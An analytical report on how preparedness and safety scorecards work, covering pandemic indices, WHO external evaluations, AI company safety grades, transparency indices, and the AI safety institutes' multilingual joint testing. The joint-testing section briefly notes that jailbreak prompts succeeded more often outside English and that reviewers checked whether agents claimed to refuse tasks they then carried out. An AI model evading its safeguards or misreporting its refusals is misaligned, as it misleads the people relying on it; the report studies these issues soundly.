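Bollyky and colleagues found a much clearer pattern for trust, with fewer infections in countries where people trusted their government and especially one another. Trust between people accounted for 16.5 per cent of the variation in infection rates, compared with 4.2 per cent for national income. If the link is causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have reduced infections worldwide by about 13 per cent, and doing the same for trust between people would have reduced them by about 40 per cent.

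The explanation is plausible because masks, distancing and quarantine work only if most people cooperate, and people cooperate more readily if they expect others to. Among middle-income and rich countries, those with more trust also vaccinated more people. But trust was not linked to the share of infected people who died. Countries with more trust also tend to have less corruption and inequality, which may be part of the cause, and the study can't separate their effects from that of trust.

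The later GHS analysis supports a similar conclusion. Of the index's six categories, the risk environment had the strongest correlation with lower mortality (−0.59), and it was the only one whose correlation held with all three sets of death estimates. So the most useful part of the index covered government and society, rather than laboratories or emergency plans. The index's makers had included public confidence in government, but only as one small item, and before the pandemic they had no way of knowing how much weight it deserved.

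This finding also helps explain the American result. The United States still ranked first in the 2021 edition, yet 40 of the 57 high-income countries in the analysis had lower mortality ratios. Ledesma and colleagues blame rules that varied by state, early obstacles to testing and mixed messages from officials.

### One disaster is a small test

Although COVID-19 reached nearly every country, it was in an important sense only one test of the index, because every country faced the same virus. The index also covers threats such as an accidental leak from a laboratory or a deliberate attack. Countries earned points for strict laboratory security, which could not have helped them against COVID-19 but might prevent the next epidemic. Bollyky and colleagues accept that capacities without a visible benefit in this pandemic may matter in another.

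The same uncertainty makes a readiness score hard to refute. When a country with a high score handles a disaster badly, the score's makers can always say that it wasn't meant to cover that kind of disaster, or that leaders failed to use the capacity they had. Both explanations may be true, but the score predicts nothing if its makers can use them to explain every failure.

Smaller outbreaks give more chances to check preparedness scores. Tanzania contained an outbreak of haemorrhagic fever within 90 days in 2023, according to allAfrica's *Africa's Health Defenses Have Improved but Its Funding Has Not* (2026). Every year or two, comparing such response times with earlier scores would test how well the scores predict detection and rapid response. It would be a weaker test of whether a whole population will accept months of restrictions.

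The first comparisons of countries after a serious AI accident would probably be misleading, as the early COVID-19 studies were, because the countries with the most safety institutions also tend to record the most failures. To compare countries fairly, researchers would need to know how many AI systems each one used and how much harm went unreported, but there is almost no data on either.

### Rising scores in Africa

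In July 2026, the Brown University Pandemic Center released a version of the index for Africa's 54 countries. Scores had risen in 52 of them since 2021. The averages come from GHS Index's *AHS Index 2026 In Brief* (2026):

| Category | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 21.9 | 31.1 |
| Detection and reporting | 26.2 | 46.2 |
| Rapid response | 32.5 | 43.9 |
| Health system | 24.3 | 37.5 |
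| Commitments to norms | 46.2 | 49.0 |
| Risk environment | 43.1 | 41.4 |
| Overall | 32.4 | 41.5 |

Much of this progress is probably real, and it may save lives in ordinary outbreaks. But little of it can be credited to the index, because a pandemic had just given every government a far stronger reason to act. The overall score had risen by only 1.4 points between 2019 and 2021. The only category whose score fell is the one most consistently linked to lower COVID-19 mortality.

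GHS Index's *Preparedness in Africa* (2026) reports that seven countries newly showed evidence of a commitment to fund health security, while 18 that had previously shown such evidence no longer did.

### How the Joint External Evaluation works

Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty revised in 2005, countries agreed to build the capacity to detect and respond to outbreaks. By 2014 few had done so, according to *US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Its Partners’ Contributions*. Because self-reporting had failed, the WHO adopted the Joint External Evaluation in February 2016, after trials in six countries.

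It works in six steps, most of which *Joint External Evaluation* describes:

1. A government asks the WHO for an evaluation in writing.
2. Its ministries score themselves. In South Sudan, a team of 25 people from ministries including health, justice, agriculture and petroleum did this in October 2017. They used 48 indicators in 19 areas, each on a scale from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (sustainable capacity), as *Joint external evaluation of the international health regulations (2005) capacity* explains.
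3. The WHO assembles about eight to 12 international experts, who read the self-assessment before they travel.
4. The experts spend about a week in the country. They discuss each of the 19 areas with their hosts and make field visits, for example to hospitals and border posts.
5. They write a report with scores and priorities, which they share more widely if the government agrees.
6. The government uses the report to write a national action plan, then tests its arrangements through exercises and reviews of real outbreaks.

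The scores are used to decide what belongs in the plan, after the experts have discussed with officials why the weak areas fall short. According to *Qatar steps up to Global Health security*, the process in Qatar was to include a follow-up visit after about five years.

The visits also provide a check on what governments report to the WHO about their own capacities. In 2016, these self-reports averaged 75 out of 100 for preparedness and 88 for surveillance. The external evaluations in *Is countries’ transparency associated with gaps between countries’ self and external evaluations* averaged 2.2 and 3.3 on the five-point scale, equivalent to 30 and 58 out of 100. The two sets cover different countries and their questions aren't identical, but gaps this large suggest that many governments overrated themselves.

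### From scores to plans and money

*Key features of sustainable capacities for risk communication in health emergencies* reports that 115 countries had completed an evaluation by October 2022, and 103 had published the report. Participation was high for a voluntary process that exposes a government's weaknesses. Of the published reports, 44 came from Africa and only two from the Americas.

Bollyky and colleagues count more than 100 evaluations but just over 60 national action plans. A plan also needs a budget, and the African figures on financing suggest that many governments struggle to provide one. Learning that its laboratories are weak doesn't make a country safer until somebody pays for the equipment and staff.

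Repeat scores are a poor measure of progress because the WHO revised the indicators in 2018 and again in June 2022, the second time to cover gaps that the pandemic had exposed. Under the 2018 edition, fewer countries received full marks on most of the indicators for communicating risks to the public. The new criteria may have been stricter, or weaker countries may have volunteered that year.

### What visitors can learn

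The WHO designed the evaluation to help each country measure its own progress, not to compare countries. Outsiders averaged the scores into a "ReadyScore" anyway, and Haider and colleagues note that politicians have compared their countries with neighbours and rivals. These comparisons may make some officials less frank. But a poor result doesn't put a country on a blacklist, as it can in a FATF evaluation, so officials have much less to lose by admitting a problem.

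Visitors can ask questions whose answers don't fit on a scale from 1 to 5. If a laboratory has the right equipment but takes ten days to return a result, the visitors can find out whether the cause is a missing chemical, a broken van or a manager who has to sign every form. A desk researcher with 140 questions would learn that the laboratory exists, but not why its results are late. The hosts can also ask how the visitors' own countries solved the same problem.

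The visiting experts may learn as much as the countries they evaluate. At eight to 12 experts per visit, 115 evaluations gave specialists roughly 900 to 1,400 chances to spend a week studying another country's system. Some of them surely took useful ideas home, but the scores can't show how many because they cover only the country being evaluated. To find out, the WHO would have to ask the experts a year later what they had changed in their own work.

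## Scorecards for AI companies

Most of the work of making frontier AI safe happens inside private companies, not in the government laboratories and border posts that visiting experts can inspect. These companies decide how thoroughly to test a model, how well to protect it from theft and when to release it. A country scorecard can improve safety only if it eventually changes those decisions. Some groups have tried to change them directly by grading the companies.

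The broadest scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which first appeared in late 2024 and now comes out twice a year. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, said the purpose of the first edition was "not to shame anybody", according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The Institute now says it wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

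### How the Institute grades a company

The July 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks (a company's published plans for handling dangerous models), existential safety, governance and information sharing. The grading has four steps:

1. Staff collect public evidence, such as test reports, company policies, news articles and results on safety benchmarks.
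2. They send each company a 35-question survey, mostly about whistleblowing, outside testing and the company's own use of its models.
3. Seven outside experts read the evidence and give letter grades in the areas they know about. They decide for themselves how much each indicator should count.
4. Staff convert the letters to numbers (an A is 4, a B is 3 and a C is 2), average the experts' grades for each area, and then average the six areas.

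The experts grade against fixed standards, so every company could get an A. But all six areas count equally toward the overall grade. Anthropic's B+ for information sharing therefore partly makes up for its D+ for existential safety, even though publishing a lot about a model doesn't make it easier to control.

The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify companies' official reports and has to assume they are truthful. It doesn't assess how much companies spend protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it. A low grade may therefore mean a company is careless or just that it publishes little, a problem the country indices share.

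The grades also reflect a point of view. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the Institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, which measures agreement with a policy more than safety. Yi Zeng sat on the Institute's two most recent panels and also led the *Global Index for AI Safety*, which used the Institute's 2024 company grades.

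### Four rounds of grades

In the first edition, Anthropic got a C, and the other five companies got a D+ or lower. The table shows the grades since then.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
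| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | | | F (0.33) |

OpenAI's latest downgrade reflects a drop of only 0.03 points, from just above the 2.3 needed for a C+ to just below it. If all seven experts graded every area, lowering about four of their 42 grades by one step, such as from B to B-, would produce that drop. One passage of the report even gives OpenAI a C+. Between December and July, two of the eight experts also left, one joined, and the Institute added indicators on major incidents and military use.

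DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in five months and then more than halved. Its safety practices probably didn't change that much. All three Chinese companies lost points in July 2026, so the experts may have changed how much credit they gave them for following domestic rules.

### What companies changed after being graded

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) made recommendations in December, and the July 2026 findings give a rough test of the index's influence. Companies mostly followed the ones that were easy to carry out.

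The clearest success is in whistleblowing. Anthropic described its whistleblower policy in the 2025 survey and promised to publish it. It had done so by July 2026, when OpenAI was the only other company with a public policy. Google DeepMind also shared details of its policy in its survey response. The index probably contributed to these disclosures, although new AI laws that protect whistleblowers also gave companies a reason to act.

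Meta followed the Institute's advice to complete the survey, and its score rose. But the experts also noticed that Meta's attitude to risk had changed after a leadership reshuffle, which may have mattered more. Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies. As the publisher, he may know things outsiders don't, but he also has an interest in saying that the survey has an impact.

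Legal requirements explain other improvements better than the scorecard does. The Future of Life Institute itself links the fuller safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. The experts praised Chinese companies in December for labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents, but Chinese regulations require both.

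Companies made much less progress on the harder recommendations. In December the Institute told Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to replace vague risk thresholds with measurable ones, and in July it repeated the advice to all three. Z.ai had said it was developing a plan for existential risk, but still got an F in that area. In December the experts criticised Anthropic for not running a human uplift trial, which tests whether a model makes people better at causing harm. In July they found that no company had run one for its graded model.

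### Weaker promises and unanswered surveys

The most serious evidence against the index is that four leading companies have weakened or dropped their commitments to pause, according to the July 2026 report. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all said in some form that they would pause if their models approached certain danger levels. Anthropic, for example, replaced a commitment to pause on its own with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. One expert wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

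The companies might have retreated further without the index, but its grades did little to discourage them. Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B- in the same edition that criticised its retreat, and Meta's rose from D+ to C-. The experts gave credit for more detailed documents, which seems to have outweighed the loss of the promise. A company that cared only about its grade could reasonably decide to write a longer framework with fewer commitments.

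Some companies also do not answer the survey. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not return the 2026 survey and took the bottom four places. In December, the five companies that answered also took the top five places. Between the two editions, Meta started answering and rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI stopped and fell from fourth to seventh.

Some of the change in the ranking probably reflects which companies cooperated with the Institute rather than which became safer. Answering the survey is itself an indicator, and the answers give the experts more to praise. xAI's biggest losses were in governance and information sharing, where answering the survey helps a company's grade most. Its grade for current harms could not fall because it was already an F. However, companies that care more about safety may also be more willing to reply.

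### Mistral's objection

Mistral, a French company, came last. It told Axios that the Institute's approach penalises open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Its business customers decide how to use its models and can add the safety controls they need. Mistral also argued that it is risky in itself for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone, and that outsiders can scrutinise open models.

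The objection has some merit. One indicator is whether a company stops customers from retraining a model to remove its safeguards, and the developer of an open model has little control over that once people have downloaded the model. Nor can the developer easily watch for misuse or withdraw a faulty model. A fair index might give more credit for the research that open models allow.

But openness doesn't explain most of Mistral's F. An open developer can publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and test a model for dangerous abilities before release. Such testing matters more for an open model, because the company can't take the model back once it's released. Alibaba also releases open models, and the experts found its results on safety benchmarks better than expected.

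### A separate index of company transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index avoids some of these arguments by scoring only what companies disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Academic researchers give a company one point for each of 100 indicators it meets, such as disclosing how much computing power it used in training. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose sharply and then fell sharply, but the method changed each time.

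| Edition | Companies | Average score | Source of the information | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | Researchers' own search | Original 100 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | Reports from the companies | Same 100 |
| 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | Reports from seven companies, researchers' search for six | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |

The 2024 rise is the best evidence that a scorecard has changed what AI companies disclose. The researchers asked companies to write their own reports, in which they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Every company that was also in the 2023 edition disclosed something new, and some set up internal procedures for preparing the reports. Since the companies wrote the reports for the index, it is hard to think of another cause. Some of the disclosures were trivial, though, and several companies earned points by explaining that they had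 not used human labour to create training data.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. Only nine indicators stayed the same and many of the others became stricter, so a company could have lost points while publishing the same information. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, which entered the index that year, scored below the average. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14 and Anthropic five.

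The researchers contacted 23 companies for the 2025 edition, and only seven submitted reports, down from 14 the year before. One company said it was too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer. Few companies seem to have worried that refusing would embarrass them.

Companies that took part still responded to feedback. After seeing their draft scores, they corrected or added to their information on about 19 indicators on average, and the average score rose by almost ten points. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about a security promise they had made to the American government on protecting models from theft. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies disclosed their security measures, and Wan and colleagues say that some did so because of the index.

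Five of the largest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) scored in the middle of the table. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a very high one. The investors in the Doing Business experiment similarly punished a bad rank more than they rewarded a good one. If this is right, a scorecard can get the lowest-scoring companies to improve, but it won't make companies compete for the top scores.

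### Evidence from polluting companies

Neither AI index can show what the companies would have done without it. Better evidence comes from environmental ratings. *How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) studied American companies rated by KLD, a research firm that advised investors who wanted to avoid irresponsible businesses.

KLD's decision to cover more companies created a natural experiment. The newly covered companies had not asked for a rating, so Chatterji and Toffel could compare later changes in their environmental performance with changes at other companies. An earlier version of their paper, *Shamed and Able*, used more than 650 companies. Those with poor ratings went on to improve more than the others, and improved most where it was cheap to do so, according to Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Social responsibility*. Companies in highly regulated industries were also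 more likely to improve, according to a summary of *How firms respond to being rated*.

This is much stronger evidence than a rise in a publisher's own score, because the researchers compared rated companies with others. Still, a company rated after an unusually dirty year would probably have improved anyway.

Later research on KLD's ratings complicates the result. Sharkey and Bromley found that companies responded to being rated, whether the rating was good or bad, according to Chicago Booth's *One way to tame polluters*. They also found that companies were more likely to cut their emissions when more of their peers were rated, The Society Pages reports. But *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) found that companies with good early ratings then did worse, so a good grade may make a company complacent.

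Bad grades also seem easier to get right than good ones. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel found in *How well do social ratings actually measure corporate social responsibility?* that KLD's "concerns" predicted slightly more pollution and more violations in later years, but its "strengths" did not accurately predict either.

AI companies have not followed the pattern so far. Of the five that got a D or D- in December 2025, only Meta had raised its score by July 2026. Seven months is a short time, and the scores are noisy. But the polluters that responded most were those that could improve cheaply or faced strict regulation. An AI company can cheaply publish a whistleblower policy, but delaying a model may cost it a lot, and few binding rules have applied to frontier models. Researchers could also check KLD's ratings against emissions data, but nobody has comparable data on the harm an AI company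 prevents.

### From a country's grade to a company's decisions

A government can require safety practices that a charity can only recommend, so grading countries might affect companies more than grading the companies themselves. This depends on whether a government that wants a better grade is able and willing to influence the companies.

Regulation is the strongest way to change how AI companies behave, and no grade from a charity has had a comparable effect. In China, companies that break AI rules can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of turnover, or made to suspend a service. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security.

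Before the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the British government published 42 best practices for frontier AI safety, and six companies released their safety policies the same day at the government's request. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues then had 15 researchers score the policies, giving two points for each practice a company met, one for a "maybe" and none for a failure. Anthropic came first with 82 per cent, followed by Google DeepMind and Microsoft (both 75), OpenAI (74), Amazon (58) and Meta (48).

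The government's request produced the documents, and the scores showed what was missing from them. For example, only Anthropic had published a policy on what it would do as its models became more capable. But the scores covered only what companies had written down. Anthropic lost points mainly because it seems to have misunderstood a section about data. All six companies met the requirement to "conduct research to advance AI safety", which was too vague to distinguish between them.

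A good grade for a country's laws does not necessarily mean that its companies are safe. The Future of Life Institute calls the European Union a leader in AI safety regulation, yet Mistral, the only European company in its index, came last. This is weak evidence, because Mistral is only one company and the EU had not yet begun enforcing its safety obligations for general-purpose models. European rules also apply to American companies that sell in Europe, so they may improve practices at companies based elsewhere. In the United States, much of the relevant legislation comes from states such as California, New York and Illinois. A national grade would put pressure on the federal government, which did not write those laws and may not want to copy them.

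Governments are also large customers. A ministry could refuse to buy a model unless the developer had published independent safety tests, and a scorecard could give countries credit for such a rule. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* already recommends that buyers use the company grades to compare how suppliers are run. In China, whether a company follows official policy can affect its eligibility for government contracts.

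But a government may value other things in a supplier more than safety. Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and then lost a contract with the US Defense Department. Purchasing rules would spread good practice only if the officials who buy AI cared about their country's safety grade, and defence officials may have little reason to.

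National pride is the least reliable way for a grade to influence a company. A president who has praised a domestic developer might be embarrassed by its F and ask it to improve, but could more easily dismiss the grade as foreign or unfair, particularly if the company is the country's main hope of competing in AI. The South Korean ministry that contacted Stanford about its AI Index wanted a higher count of notable Korean models, and a government might press for a better safety grade for its developer in the same way. Pride would also have no effect in the many countries without a frontier developer, where a better grade could affect companies only through the rules for selling AI there and the government's purchases.

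## Sharing AI safety knowledge without scores

Governments and AI companies already share some safety knowledge without scores, so a scorecard is useful only for what it adds. Government institutes test models together through an international network, and companies answer a common set of questions under the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023.

### The network of institutes

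The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its mission statement (2024), the network said its members aimed to advance AI safety and suggest ways to minimise harm.

About a year later, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. According to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025), the new name reflected a "re-focus" on developing testing and evaluation methods. The work probably changed less than the name, because the joint tests had already concentrated on methods. But a network devoted to measurement has less reason to discuss what governments should do when a model fails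 a test.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, count three published joint exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, covered languages and cybersecurity. The third, in July 2025, covered AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. The United States did not take part in the third, and Adan and colleagues found none published since. The network has instead turned to written guidance. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first best-practice document, which advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and keeping records of each test.

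### Two models in ten languages

The language part of the second exercise shows what the institutes can learn from each other. They wanted to know whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English, and whether another AI model can reliably judge the answers. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe how it worked:

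1. The institutes translated test prompts from English into nine other languages, and native speakers checked the translations. This produced more than 6,000 new prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.
2. Singapore's institute, which led the exercise, put the prompts to Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, two models that anyone can download.
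3. A third AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal.
4. People from the institutes judged the answers in one to three languages each. If they disagreed with the AI judge, the human verdict counted.

The human judges accepted 85.1 per cent of one model's answers on average and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and jailbreaks were the biggest problem. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak prompts. However, both models protected privacy better in some other languages than in English.

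The AI judge was much less reliable in some languages than in others:

| Language | Answers on which the AI judge and humans disagreed |
|---|---|
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

Most often, the AI judge accepted an answer that began with a warning and then helped anyway. In one prompt, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a named man's hair. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what the test would need. The AI judge accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, while the human judge rejected it because it seemed to encourage the test.

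A ranking for Japanese based only on the AI judge could put the two models in the wrong order. The judge disagreed with people on 18.9 per cent of Japanese answers, which is larger than the average gap of 11.4 percentage points between the models.

During the testing, the institutes added a "not applicable" label for answers that fitted neither verdict. Canada's institute reported that it had translated the Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong but judged the answers in a Canadian legal and cultural context, so some prompts no longer tested for misuse. Vij and colleagues caution that most languages had few human judges and that the results come from a single run.

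The third exercise applied several of these lessons. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes used two AI judges instead of one and tried translating the judges' instructions into the language of the test. They also asked the human judges to record more about each answer, such as whether the agent had invented details or claimed to refuse a task that it then carried out. These changes didn't solve the problem. Adan and colleagues report that AI judging in the third exercise was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, although Kiswahili had been among the better languages in the second exercise.

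This is the best-documented case so far of AI safety institutes learning from shared evidence. They found a fault together and changed their method within five months. Singapore also put the prompts and metrics into Moonshot, its free testing toolkit, so other countries can repeat the test. But the exercises were designed to improve testing, so they can't show whether any developer made a model safer.

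The institutes also avoided sharing the kinds of findings that are hardest to share. OECD's *AI Safety Institutes* explains that findings about a model can be commercially sensitive or affect national security, and that institutes have different legal powers. Testing downloadable models with public benchmarks largely avoids these problems. Vij and colleagues don't reveal which model got which results, even though the two models' scores differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories in Kiswahili. A Kenyan ministry choosing between them would need to know which was which. It could run the published test itself, but only if it had the staff and computers.

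### Members that don't run the tests

Kenya is the network's only African member. In the second exercise, its staff judged the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis. In the third, they also wrote ten new fraud tasks, covering phishing and impersonation, and the tools the agents would use. But Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any exercise. The lead institute ran Kenya's tasks and scored them by its own rules.

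Canada has no documented model runs either, so national income can't fully explain the division of work. The records don't show whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles. Either way, an institute that has never run the tests will find it harder to repeat them when a new model comes out. A scorecard that gave a point for taking part would treat Kenya and Singapore alike, which is a good reason not to rely on membership. The World Internet Conference's assessment similarly found that twice as many countries did well at joining international mechanisms as at sharing risk information.

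Countries without an institute have even less influence. The second and third exercises tested models in Telugu, and the third added Hindi, although India is not a member. The pilot reported results in Swahili and Yoruba, but there is no documented African role in that analysis. Non-members can use the published prompts and guidance, but they don't help decide which dangers the institutes test for. China is also outside the network, so members can't use the network to compare methods with the Chinese government, which oversees several leading developers.

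Some countries are outside the network because of how it chose its members. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from an American think tank, Germany and Italy signed the network's founding document and were potential members, but the United States announced Kenya as the final initial member instead. Germany and Italy still have indirect representation through the European Union. OECD's *Safer together* suggests that other groups of countries could copy this arrangement and work with the network through bodies such as the African Union. That seems more realistic than expecting every small country to hire its own testers, though a regional body would also need computers and access to models to do more than translate and annotate.

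### What companies report under the Hiroshima process

The Hiroshima AI Process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025, the OECD launched a reporting framework to go with it. Companies answer 39 questions, such as how they identify risks, protect their systems and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers under each company's name. The OECD doesn't grade the answers and states on the framework's website that it doesn't verify them.

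*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviews the 24 reports that organisations had submitted by late November 2025. Japanese organisations wrote nine of them and American ones seven. Canada and Germany accounted for two each, and South Korea, Romania, Israel and Denmark for one each. None came from China or France, so Mistral, which finished last in the Future of Life Institute's index, had not submitted one. Eighteen of the organisations were large, and OECD (2025) names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the participants. An organisation can volunteer only if its country belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or has adopted the OECD's AI principles.

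OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the OECD's analysis of the first 20 reports. Many organisations tested their systems by attacking them, and developers of the most capable models had set thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Larger technology companies had more advanced ways of evaluating risk. Tools that help people identify AI-generated content, such as watermarks, were still uncommon. Several participants also found that writing the report improved coordination between their technical, legal and executive teams. Nobody checked the answers, so actual practice may be worse than reported.

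The answers are hard to compare, even though every organisation got the same questions. Bogen and colleagues found that 13 organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on models. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Most didn't clearly separate what a company already did from what it planned to do, and few gave figures such as error rates. This was partly because many questions were only about whether an organisation did something. The OECD's *From black box AI to operational AI transparency*, written from an industry perspective, calls the disclosures "comparable, repeatable". The questions can be repeated every year, but a customer can't learn much by comparing one company's general policy with another's account of a single model.

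The OECD released a simpler version in May 2026, partly to help smaller companies take part. More than 50 companies had pledged to complete it (OECD, 2026). *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, describes the new version as an improvement but points out that it has no questions about which risks a company faces or which safeguard deals with which risk, so a company could complete the form without naming a single risk.

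### Would grades make companies less honest?

Researchers from the University of Tokyo showed a draft scoring system to a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025. Several participants strongly objected, according to the OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. They feared that simple rankings would discourage companies from taking part and lead those that did to write reports that looked good instead of being open.

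Grading could discourage companies from reporting their failures. Suppose one company reports that its testers got past its safeguards in eight of 100 attempts and explains how, while another writes only that it tests its systems rigorously. Other developers can learn much more from the first report, but if a grader counts admitted failures against the first company, it may be as vague as the second next year or stop reporting altogether. Half as many companies wrote reports for the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2025 as in 2024, which gives this worry some support. But the index also changed its method, so the grades may not have been the reason.

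Supporters of grades can reply that companies now get little credit for contributing. Bogen and colleagues note that outsiders struggle to tell which companies have stronger practices, so a company that wants to improve its reputation has less reason to report. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations in the task force that helped develop the framework had submitted a report, even though they knew about it. Bogen and colleagues also suggest that companies may resist comparison because it would expose their gaps, which is a reason to discount some of the objections in Tokyo.

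CSIS cites car safety ratings as an encouraging example. An American government agency crash-tests new cars and rates them out of five stars, and manufacturers advertise good ratings. But because the agency does the testing, a manufacturer can't easily get more stars by keeping quiet about a fault. A grade based on a company's own unverified answers would lack that protection.

The results from the two channels so far only partly support either side. The Hiroshima reports are ungraded, but they are mostly general and contain few accounts of failures that others could learn from, probably because customers, regulators and competitors can read them. The absence of grades is therefore not enough to make companies candid. Grading the reports would reduce candour less than the objectors fear, because they contain little of it now, but it could still drive companies away.

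The institutes were more open in the joint tests. Singapore led the exercise and helped document where its AI judge went wrong, and Canada described the problem with its Cantonese prompts. Nobody was scoring either country, and the models' results were anonymous, so no developer had a reason to complain. That fits the experience of expert visits in health, where officials can admit problems with few consequences. But the institutes were admitting faults in a shared experiment. An institute would find it much harder to admit that it had approved a dangerous model, and the published tests give no evidence that the members would tell each other about that.

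The evidence for grades is also mixed. The 50 pledges suggest that a simpler form can attract companies without a ranking, though a pledge is much easier to make than a report. Getting more companies to report won't make the reports more informative. Grades might, if they rewarded specific answers, but better questions might too, and they would probably put off fewer participants.

Grades seem most likely to help with things that outsiders can already check, such as whether a company submitted a report or whether an institute ran a test and published its method. They are most likely to do harm when they depend on failures that only the company or institute knows about. Adan and colleagues' record of who designed and ran each joint test, for example, uses information that outsiders can check. It shows what each member contributed, and they could compile it without any institute having to admit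 a failure.

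## How to design an AI safety scorecard and measure its effect

A publisher that grades only what outsiders can check must still decide how to present the grades, where to get the evidence and which countries to hold to the same standard. Those decisions affect how easily governments can game the scorecard and how much they can learn from it.

### Ranks and tiers

A ranking puts more pressure on governments than tiers do, but it usually implies more precision than the data allow. Høyland, Moene and Willumsen (2012), in *The tyranny of international index rankings*, examined this problem in Doing Business and two other indices. They treated each indicator as an imperfect sign of one underlying quality, such as how business-friendly a country's rules are:

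indicator value = constant + (weight × underlying quality) + error

Nobody can observe the underlying quality, so it is estimated, along with the size of the errors, from how the indicators vary together. If every indicator put countries in the same order, the ranking would be certain. The more the indicators disagree, the wider the range of ranks a country could plausibly hold.

The ranges for Doing Business ranks were very wide. The World Bank had praised Georgia's climb to 18th place, but the 2009 version of the paper by Høyland and colleagues put the 95 per cent range for its rank at 14th to 60th. Saudi Arabia, officially 23rd, had a range of 18th to 74th. Only Singapore, New Zealand, the United States and Hong Kong were almost certainly in the top ten, and more than 100 countries were nearly impossible to tell apart. According to the University of Oslo's *Dubious rankings with great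 political significance*, the research led the World Bank to present its rankings with slightly less certainty.

The method assumes that there is a single quality to measure, which may be wrong for AI safety. A country can have strict laws and no testers, since these are separate activities, and then the disagreement between indicators isn't error. If so, there is even less reason to rank countries, because no single quality exists to rank them on.

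Index makers' choices add more uncertainty. The OECD handbook recommends recalculating an index with different indicators, weights and ways of combining scores, and showing the range of ranks each country gets. A publisher that insists on a ranking should do at least this, and treat two countries as tied if their order depends on the weights.

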